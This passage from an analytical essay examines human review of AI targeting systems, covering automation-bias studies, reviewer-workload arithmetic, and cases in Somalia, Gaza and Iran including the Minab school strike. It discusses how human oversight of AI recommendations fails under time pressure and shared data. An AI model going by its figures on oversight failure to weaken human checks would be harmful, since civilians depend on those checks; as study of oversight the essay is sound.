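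The two cases can't show which service had the better approach. Both systems operated for decades, and these incidents became famous because they ended in disaster. A fair comparison would need counts of the wrong identifications that Patriot crews caught and the right ones that AEGIS crews accepted, and nobody has published either.

### From cadets to officers in combat

None of these experiments tested serving officers with a real targeting system. The closest substitute is research on experienced professionals who receive wrong advice in their own field, and its results are less encouraging than the West Point result. In one study that Romeo and Conti review, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI help. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced and from 82 percent to 46 percent among the most experienced. Experienced radiologists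 were less likely to accept a wrong high-risk rating, but errors of omission were similar in all the groups. In another study, wrong automatic readings of electrocardiograms cut the accuracy of cardiology trainees from 85 percent to 42 percent.

Newer and more capable AI has not removed the problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals. They also thought that training and instructions could not prevent it, but the West Point study gives some reason to doubt this.

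The design of the aircraft task probably made automation bias less likely than it would be in Maven. Respondents had to give an answer before they saw any advice. In Maven, the yellow box appears around the vehicle first, so the analyst may never form an independent opinion. In one experiment in Romeo and Conti's review, people who saw the AI's judgment first were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong than people who judged first. The cadets also had nothing else to do during the task, whereas people in the 1993 flight simulation missed failures when they had other work. Their adviser was wrong half the time, while a system good enough to field may be right for days.

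Danger might make officers more careful, but it may also make them want help. In another study from the same review, participants in a high-risk condition trusted a warning system more than the other participants did, although the system was right only 70 percent of the time in both conditions. They still divided their attention well enough to monitor it. However, the danger in an experiment is artificial, and researchers cannot ethically reproduce what the crew of the Vincennes faced.

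Serving officers will therefore probably approve some wrong labels and dismiss some right ones, as the air-defence crews appear to have done. The West Point figures can't show how often this would happen. An armed force could get a better estimate by adding known errors to a realistic exercise without telling the officers which labels are wrong. The exercise would also include some targets and some protected buildings that the software fails to flag.

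## What a human reviewer can catch

Some wrong targets will get through even if the officer reviewing the machine's nominations has neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion and gives the software as much weight as its record deserves. To stop a mistake, the reviewer needs enough time to look, information from outside the machine's own sources, the skill to judge it, and the authority to reject the target. Having three of these rarely makes up for lacking the fourth. An officer with an hour to spare, a new photograph and ten years' experience may see that a covered truck is a drilling rig, but the drone will still hit it if nobody has to act on the officer's objection.

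### Time

The average time per target is simple to work out:

minutes per target = reviewers on duty × minutes available ÷ number of targets

If 1,000 targets had to be reviewed in a day of 1,440 minutes, 20 reviewers on duty at all times would have about 29 minutes for each target, and five would have about seven. Meals, handovers and second opinions would reduce that time. Keeping 20 reviewers on duty would take about 60 people on eight-hour shifts. If the software nominated three candidates for each of the 1,000 targets that officers approved, 20 reviewers would have less than ten minutes per candidate.

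A thousand targets a day is a realistic load. American forces struck more than that in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, and CSIS estimates that this was ten times what was possible before Maven. The total doesn't show how long each review took, because planners had probably put many of those targets on file long before. The important question for an old target is whether anyone has time to check that the file is still right.

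Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* converts the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour into one every 3.6 seconds. This is the pace of the whole cell, so 20 people working in parallel would each have 72 seconds for each decision. Many decisions would be quick dismissals of obvious lorries, leaving more time for the difficult cases. But the average is a poor guide, since most targets may need two minutes and a few may need a day, for example to get a new satellite picture. Nadibaidze argues in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* that analysts and operators need time and space to think about a system's effects in the particular context. A reviewer must be able to put a target aside without holding up the queue.

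When software writes plans faster, human review becomes the main delay. In DASH-2, the Air Force's test of weapon matching, the tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds and people wrote three in about 16 minutes, which makes the software about 400 times as fast per plan. If we assume an officer needs two minutes to check each plan, writing and checking takes about 20 minutes for the ten machine plans and 22 minutes for the three human ones. The software is then between three and four times as fast per checked plan. That is still a large gain, but any further gain has to come from faster checking, because writing accounts for only eight seconds of the software's total.

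Two minutes may also be too short. Breaking Defense pointed out that subtle errors like those in DASH-2 are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct. One company's tool produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, which would take a single reviewer over 200 hours to check at two minutes each. Commanders need only the best of them, but according to the Department of War, Ohlund welcomed this output because it lets commanders run several "kill chains", or sequences from finding a target to striking it, at the same time. Someone would then need to check a plan for each chain.

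### Independent information

A second formula gives the number of mistakes that survive review:

wrong targets approved = targets × error rate × share of errors missed

If 5 percent of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong and the reviewers miss 40 percent of the errors, they approve 20 wrong targets. This calculation is weak because it uses a single miss rate, when a reviewer may be good at catching one kind of error and unable to catch another. A careful reviewer can look at a picture the software has misread and disagree with it. But if the reviewer checks the target against the same outdated record the software used, everything will match, and the share of these errors missed will be close to 100 percent.

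In the following illustration, 30 of the 50 wrong targets come from misread pictures and 20 from outdated records. Each reviewer works separately, and any one of them can reject a target.

| | Misread pictures | Outdated records |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets nominated | 30 | 20 |
| Share that each reviewer misses | 40% | 100% |
| Approved after one reviewer | 12 | 20 |
| Approved after three reviewers | 2 | 20 |

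Tripling the staff removes most of the remaining errors in the first column and none in the second.

The school in Minab, Iran, appears to be a case of this kind. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, the building once belonged to a military base. Between 2013 and 2016, somebody fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. These changes were visible in publicly available satellite pictures, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the building as military. Officers at US Central Command reportedly used that data to produce the coordinates without comparing it with current imagery. The New York Times (2026) reported that many officers would have been responsible for verifying the data. Having many reviewers gave little protection if they all relied on the same data,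 but even one reviewer with a recent picture could have noticed the sports field.

An independent source can help a reviewer catch the software's mistakes even if it is less accurate than the software. Suppose the software is wrong about 5 percent of 1,000 targets, a separate source, such as a database of public buildings, is wrong about 20 percent, and their errors are independent. The separate source would contradict the software on 40 of its 50 mistakes. It would also contradict it on 190 targets that the software had right, leaving reviewers with 230 disagreements to settle. If an armed force adds independent information without giving reviewers more time, they may click through the warnings.

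### Skill and its decay

In the DASH-3 experiment, people's plans were valid 48 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the best tool. If those people reviewed the tool's plans, the weaker planners would be correcting the stronger one. According to Nellis Air Force Base, which hosted the experiment, a machine plan accounted for risk, fuel, time limits, the mix of forces and the route. A reviewer has to judge all of these and how they fit together.

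Recognising a bad plan can be easier than writing a good one. An officer who would never have thought of a certain tanker route may still see that it passes too close to an enemy missile battery. Suppose a reviewer judges any plan correctly 80 percent of the time. If three out of 100 plans are faulty, the reviewer would on average stop 2.4 faulty plans and reject about 19 good ones. Losing about eight good plans for each bad one caught seems a small loss if the bad plan would destroy a school, but much too great a loss if the good plans would have stopped missiles aimed at a city.

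In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic argument that people who monitor an automated process get worse at the job over time. She wrote about chemical plants and aircraft cockpits, where a computer ran the process and a person watched in case something went wrong. People recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it, and they learn to control a process only by doing it and seeing the results. The operators of that time had once run their plants by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

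Something similar could happen to analysts. Before Maven, they spent nearly all their time gathering data, which was tedious but may have taught them what an ordinary week in a town looks like. An analyst who has only confirmed yellow boxes might not know that well-drillers come every spring. Bainbridge also observed that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a reviewer with seven minutes per target doesn't have time for that.

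Bainbridge argued that a person asked to monitor an automated decision has been given "an impossible task". If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the person can't check in real time whether the computer is following its rules. The person can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But the engineers brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough, so the monitor has no better standard to apply.

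Bainbridge's argument that monitoring a computer is an impossible task for a human is strongest when the reviewer has only the computer's information and must judge the same question. A reviewer who checks a different question has a better chance. A lawyer who can't recalculate a weapon-matching plan can still phone a colleague and ask whether a targeted barracks has become a clinic. This requires a source of information outside the plan, but no greater skill at planning.

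An officer reviewing a target, unlike a pilot in flight, can also often safely do nothing. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and noted that an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. An officer who is unsure about a parked truck can usually leave it alone. Missile defence is more like flying an aircraft, because people may die within seconds if the officer does nothing.

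Bainbridge also suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. They should learn general strategies, because trainers can't rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise. If people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, Bainbridge argued, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. In targeting, this would mean giving up some of the speed that armies buy the software for.

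Another reply is that some skills are not worth preserving. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the angle better than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. This is convincing for catapult launches, which hardly vary and have results everyone can see, but less so for choosing targets, where the circumstances change and it is harder to tell whether a choice was right.

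### Authority

A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) to the defence secretary cites a report that one analyst questioned the assessment of the Minab building as early as 2019, yet the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", repeatedly ignored warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the target-development software displayed the alerts.

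If these accounts are right, the analyst had the skill and the information, and the software flagged the age of the data, but neither the analyst's doubt nor the alert got the building off the list. In the formula, an error that a reviewer notices but can't stop counts as missed. The accounts rest on unnamed sources and a senator's summary, so we can't tell from them who ignored what. More than one requirement may have failed at once. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on an unreleased Pentagon review that blamed old imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI.

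Kaine asked the department which formal procedures analysts can use to report a concern, and which of them lead to a new review of the target. The second question matters more, because an analyst can write a memo in any organisation, but under American doctrine even an intelligence agency's answer during target vetting doesn't restrict the commander. A stronger rule would automatically suspend a target until somebody resolved the doubt. Commanders would have reason to dislike this rule, because one overcautious analyst could hold up a lawful attack.

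### Results when people and AI decide together

Experiments outside the military show how often a person improves on a machine's answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people alone, AI alone and the two together, and measured each difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary.

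On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each task. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy. With the AI they reached 69 percent, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identified birds with 81 percent accuracy on their own and 90 percent with the AI, so the combination did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

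Analysts still beat Maven at recognising military vehicles in 2024, so that task resembles the bird task. DASH-3 resembles the hotel review task. The AI in these experiments is now old, so the averages are a poor guide to current tools. The pattern is more worrying, because as AI improves, a human reviewer will lower the score on more tasks.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reply that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with feedback. Human–AI combinations did slightly better than the stronger partner alone when people got feedback, by 0.12 standard deviations, and worse when they didn't, by 0.17. Explanations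 of the AI's answers seemed to improve performance when people also got feedback and to reduce it when they didn't.

Berger and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is tentative. Neither 0.12 nor 0.17 is clearly different from zero, and no study randomly assigned who received feedback. They also warn that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning. Targeting staff often get such feedback, since a strike on a misidentified truck can look like a success.

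### Dividing the cases between people and AI

If people make a strong system worse, one answer is to give them only the cases where they help. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised January 2026) develops a rule for choosing those cases and tests it on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements were true. For each statement, they saw an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, could search the web, and then learned the right answer. They were paid for accuracy.

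The participants were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost the same as if they had simply followed the AI. When the AI estimated a 50 percent chance that a statement was true, following it was no better than chance, but people were right 62 percent of the time. They did worse than the AI when its estimate was close to 0 or 100 percent, because they gave the estimate too little weight. They also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the estimate was 100 percent than when it was 50 percent.

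Agarwal and colleagues attribute participants' tendency to put in less effort yet still overrule the AI to overconfidence. Participants trusted their own information too much, even when they had gathered little of it. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29 percent were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists found that distrust of the AI was the main problem instead. Professional officers might be more like the radiologists.

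The rule follows from these results. Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and *V*(*x*) the share of such cases that people judge correctly after seeing *x*. Following the AI gives an accuracy of *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. A person should decide when *V*(*x*) is higher than that, and the machine should decide otherwise. In this experiment, the rule assigned people the cases where *x* was between 33 and 69 percent.

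A second stage with new participants tested several ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI, in every case | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked best, and people contributed something the AI lacked. Showing people the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases made almost no difference.

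The rule depends on conditions that an army choosing targets may not meet. The AI's probabilities must be accurate, so that about 90 percent of the statements it rates at 90 percent are true. The experimental Air Force program that reported 90 percent confidence was correct about a quarter of the time, and the rule would have accepted its labels without a human check. Developers can adjust the probabilities with new data. Agarwal and colleagues expect this to work for slow changes, but an enemy can change its methods suddenly.

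Developers also need to know the right answers to estimate *V*(*x*). The fact-checking study had a database of labelled statements based on Wikipedia, but no such database exists for whether an attack was proportionate. The rule would also work less well if people had no information of their own. The study's participants could search the web, whereas a reviewer who reads the same target file as the software has little to add in the uncertain cases that the rule assigns to people.

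Finally, the experiment counted every mistake equally. Suppose striking a harmless object is *k* times as bad as sparing a real target. If the object has probability *x* of being a target, the expected harm is *k*(1 − *x*) from striking it and *x* from sparing it, so striking is the better choice only if *x* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). That threshold is 50 percent when *k* is 1, about 95 percent when *k* is 20, and about 99 percent when *k* is 100. Agarwal and colleagues note that designers can build other goals into their method. But somebody would have to choose *k*, which would change with the number of people nearby and the danger the target poses, and the law requires a person to answer for that judgment.

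An army could adopt half of the rule more safely by letting software dismiss objects that are almost certainly harmless and sending everything else to human reviewers. If the software mistakenly dismissed a launcher, people could still die, but the software would never approve a strike by itself. Reviewers would also have more time for each remaining case.

### Whether required oversight makes things worse

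Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring human review can itself do harm. Green examined 41 policies on the use of algorithms by civilian bodies such as courts, police forces and welfare offices, and writes that most of the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant, typically for the worse.

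Green also concludes that if review doesn't catch errors, requiring it gives officials and the public false reassurance, and lets agencies adopt systems that they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon. Agencies and suppliers can then promote an algorithm as better than people, and point to the human reviewer when someone questions it. Nadibaidze quotes Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency that ran Project Maven, calling Maven a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". The description is accurate, but if Green is right, it doesn't show that the people who use Maven catch its mistakes.

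Human reviewers sometimes catch an AI's errors, so Green's claim about what people can do is too broad if it means that reviewers never help. Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The people in the bird task and the fact-checking experiment also improved on the AI when they had knowledge it lacked. Green accepts that better design could help, for example by asking people for a preliminary answer before they see the machine's, but doubts that design or training can solve the whole problem.

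Kahn agrees that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, but is more hopeful about armed forces. They can test systems, write procedures and train users far more thoroughly than most organisations, and they have decades of experience with automated equipment. This is a good reply to the charge that reviewers are unprepared, but it doesn't address Green's objection that even perfect review could make a wrong use of AI look acceptable.

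Green would still allow human review, but an agency would first have to show, with evidence, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned form of review works. The public would then have to approve the agency's case. An army could produce such evidence, but if it published it, an enemy might learn which mistakes its reviewers tend to miss.

Green is also concerned about who gets blamed. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" rather than the software, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective had done poor work, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system. The same division of responsibility applies to targeting. If commanders want 1,000 targets a day and assign five officers to review them, the commanders are responsible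 for limiting each review to seven minutes, even when an officer approves a wrong target.

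## What happened in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

Armed forces rarely disclose which of their strikes involved AI, so outsiders must rely on casualty counts, leaks and official statements. Somalia, Gaza and Iran have left the most public evidence. In all three cases, the known accounts describe a person approving the strikes and differ mainly on how much that person checked.

### Maven's early years in Somalia and Syria

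In December 2017 the Pentagon brought Maven's vision models to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that housed American special forces. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) divides the American air campaign there into the periods before and after that date. The analysis was a project of The Intercept and Airwars, a London group that collects reports of air strikes and counts the civilians they harm. The deaths per strike in the third row are calculated from the results given in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

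| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths resulted from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher average toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven to a little over one in five, but with only 64 strikes in the first period, that change could easily be due to chance.

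Maven may have helped increase the number of strikes, since finding more targets was one of its purposes. But the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed that standard, let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors.

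The increase also seems to have started before Maven arrived. The War Horse, an American news site on military affairs, used Airwars data to count 19 strikes in 2016. If the two counts are comparable, most of the 64 earlier strikes took place in the first eleven months of 2017, when the new policy was taking effect and Maven was not yet in the country. The War Horse also reported that in 2016 the Obama administration had widened the authority to strike.

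Isolating Maven's effect would require comparing strikes that used it with strikes that didn't, under the same rules. The Pentagon doesn't release that information, and Shabibi accepts that a firm conclusion is "nigh impossible". In the Intercept version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) adds that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The lack of evidence is a fair answer to people who claim that it did, including Palantir, which told the reporters that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. However, the same data can't show that Maven increased the harm.

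The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command accepted responsibility for only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, in more than a decade of operations in Somalia. Yet the command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 alone that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

Manson's book on Maven puts the accuracy of the project's early detectors below 30 percent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. An unreliable detector is more dangerous in such a place, but nobody outside the military knows how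 often analysts there acted on Maven's detections.

More is known about one detection in Syria. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who later told the American broadcaster NPR that his friends had been driving him home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

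If Barakat's account is right, Maven did its own task correctly, because there was a vehicle on the road. But it could not establish that the men inside were farm labourers, and a more accurate detector would still have drawn the commander's attention to them.

The military has only once openly linked Maven to particular strikes of this period and later acknowledged harm to a civilian in them. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets that American forces had just attacked in Iraq. Airwars calls this the first such statement about individual strikes. Local reports said that up to three civilians had died. The Pentagon later admitted one casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The admission doesn't show whether the software had picked out the wrong object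 or al-Rawi was close to the right one.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military used two main systems to find targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender proposed people.

Israeli officers have talked openly about the Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that Israel used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. He said Israel attacked about half of those. In November 2023, +972, a magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, quoted a source who said that a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend much time on it.

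Most of the public account of Lavender comes from unnamed officers. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six of them for an article that +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published in April 2024. They said the program had learned the habits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as frequently changing phones or addresses. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to either group's military wing. The army set the score that put a person on the list, which reached about 37,000 names at one point early in the war.

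The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent of them correct, after which the army approved the list for general use. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

Checking the target's sex could catch some errors, because the groups' military wings do not include women, so any woman on the list was there by mistake. But it could not catch a man with a militant's old phone, or a police officer whose calls and movements resembled a fighter's. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly, and most of the men among them would have passed the check.

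Checking a sample was a sensible precaution, and it measured the right thing, the share of the program's flags that were correct. But the staff who checked the sample presumably relied on much the same intelligence as the program, and so shared its mistakes. That share could also change whenever the army lowered the cut-off score to get more names.

According to Abraham's sources, another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a listed man entered his family home, and the army often bombed him there. They also said the army stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior militants, to save time. Skipping these assessments removes an army's best chance of discovering that it has killed the wrong man.

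The Israeli military denied the central claim, telling the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said the system the officers had described was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It added that analysts must examine each target independently and that nobody treats the database as a list of people whom soldiers may attack.

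A recorded talk from February 2023 weakens the first part of that denial. In it, an Israeli intelligence colonel described software that starts with some known members of an armed group and finds others who resemble them. The colonel also said that people make the decisions, consistent with the rest of the military's answer. So there is good evidence that Israel had a tool of this kind, but the 20-second and 10 percent figures come only from a few anonymous soldiers. The Washington Post reported in December 2024, also from unnamed sources, that before the war the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that it then reduced this to one. If so, the official rule was stricter than a 20-second glance, and practice may have varied between units.

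Later reporting put more weight on how many civilian deaths commanders were willing to accept. The New York Times reviewed military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often approved a strike only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit had rarely reached ten. The order also let them target thousands of ordinary fighters whom Israel had not previously treated as a priority. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had kept to the law. Abraham's sources had given a similar limit of 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior militant.

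A simplified example shows how much the limit matters. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes, each aimed at one listed man, and each kills 15 bystanders. If ten of the men are on the list by mistake, 1,510 civilians die. A perfect list would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 160 of those people. Keeping the flawed list but lowering the limit to five bystanders would save at least 1,000. Fifteen was a ceiling, not an average, so these figures are not estimates for Gaza, but they suggest that the argument over Lavender's accuracy concerns the smaller part of the harm.

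The software still helped cause the larger part. Officers could apply a limit of 15 or 20 only when they had someone to attack, and a list of 37,000 names gave them far more occasions to do so than a list of a few hundred senior commanders would have.

### The pace of the war in Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war in Iran. By the 38th day they had struck over 13,000, according to a White House count that Klare cites. Some news reports give this period as a month. The targets included over 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Central Command had struck 5,500 by 11 March, the twelfth day, so the average fell from about 460 targets a day over the first twelve days to about 290 a day afterwards.

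Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said publicly on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and that people would always decide what to shoot. The next day, the Pentagon's chief AI officer publicly described Maven's role in planning the strikes.

The details come from unnamed sources. A Washington Post report, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), says that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them during the planning. Two people familiar with its use told the Post that combining Maven with the language model Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time work. Anthropic also referred to Claude's use in the attack in a lawsuit against the government, but it cited press reports, so the filing is not independent confirmation.

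The accounts differ on how much the language model did. The Decoder reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents, and says language models are far from able to make targeting decisions.

A program can "suggest" a target that people had already identified. The United States had been compiling lists of targets in Iran for decades, so a program could suggest 1,000 targets by pulling entries from such a list and putting them in order. The public evidence supports the claim that planners had a language model available in the software they used to build their lists. It doesn't show that the model nominated any particular building, and no public account describes the model assessing the school in Minab.

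### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Associated Press reconstructed that morning in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40. Teachers in Minab then phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. The missiles hit about an hour after the first bombs, while some families were still waiting.

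Eight munitions experts told the Post that a video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has them. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the adjacent compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A stray missile is therefore unlikely, and somebody had almost certainly entered the school's coordinates.

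The school was also easy to find. Walls and entrances separated it from the naval base by 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters report in The Business Standard, describes the school's public website. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

Only anonymous officials have described what happened inside the American military. According to the Post, the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with its own number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the school's entry. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, the database dates to the 1980s. Staff still enter much of the information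 by hand, and its automated replacement is years late.

The sources disagree about what kind of military site the school's entry described. The Los Angeles Times reported that it described a naval facility. One person told the Post that the entry called the site a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the planners had confused the two.

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. An American official similarly told the AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years earlier, but that the people who developed targets did not know. These accounts are consistent with the letter from Senator Kaine's office about an analyst's doubts in 2019, but all of them may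 come from the same few officials.

Staff then reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The New York Times reported that they had used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the age of the imagery can't fully explain the mistake, because a picture from 2019 would have shown walls, entrances and a play area that were already several years old. A reviewer who asked whether the building still belonged to the base could have noticed them, but one who only confirmed that it still stood at the listed coordinates would have found nothing wrong.

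Target vetting, the optional check on whether intelligence is accurate and current, was the step most likely to raise that question. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Three people who know the process told the Post that the military may not have rechecked older targets, given the speed and scale of the campaign, but they did not claim to know that this had happened.

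Another safeguard was the no-strike list of protected places. Wes Bryant, one of the few insiders to speak under his own name, worked at the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians. He told the AP that staff cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had stopped the centre's work on updating the list. But he also said everyone knew the list was out of date while he worked there, so the cuts probably prolonged an existing problem.

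Nobody has said publicly who approved the target. A three-star commander usually approves targets, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive. An entry that read "naval facility" would have given no reason to refer the target to someone more senior.

The building was a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance. It had stood in the same place for years, unlike a launcher, which may drive away within the hour. The military could have left it until the second week of the war while somebody looked for a recent photograph. Time was short because the military had decided to attack so many places at once.

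### How many people died

The lowest figure, at least 108 bodies, is an estimate that doctors at the local hospital made on the day of the attack. They warned that it was probably too low. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor later gave a toll of 156. Amnesty International uses the same number. Airwars spent months checking identities and confirmed the names of 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. It puts the total at 157 to 168.

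Iranian state media settled on a death toll of 168 within days. In March the chair of the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, quoted by UN News (2026), said more than 168 people had died. By September the mission had lowered its count to 157, including 123 children. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave a figure of about 180.

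The best-supported figure is 157, because investigators matched it to named people. It could still rise, since the blast left some bodies unrecognisable and the AP found in July that no complete list of the dead was available. The highest figures come from the first months, when Iran had shut down the internet and independent investigators could not reach the site.

### Old data or too much trust in software

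In March, officials mostly blamed people. Some told the New York Times that "human error in wartime" was a more likely cause than new technology. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the analysts who build target lists from intelligence and satellite photographs. They argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake because it can take in far more information than people, and that even an internet search would have found the school.

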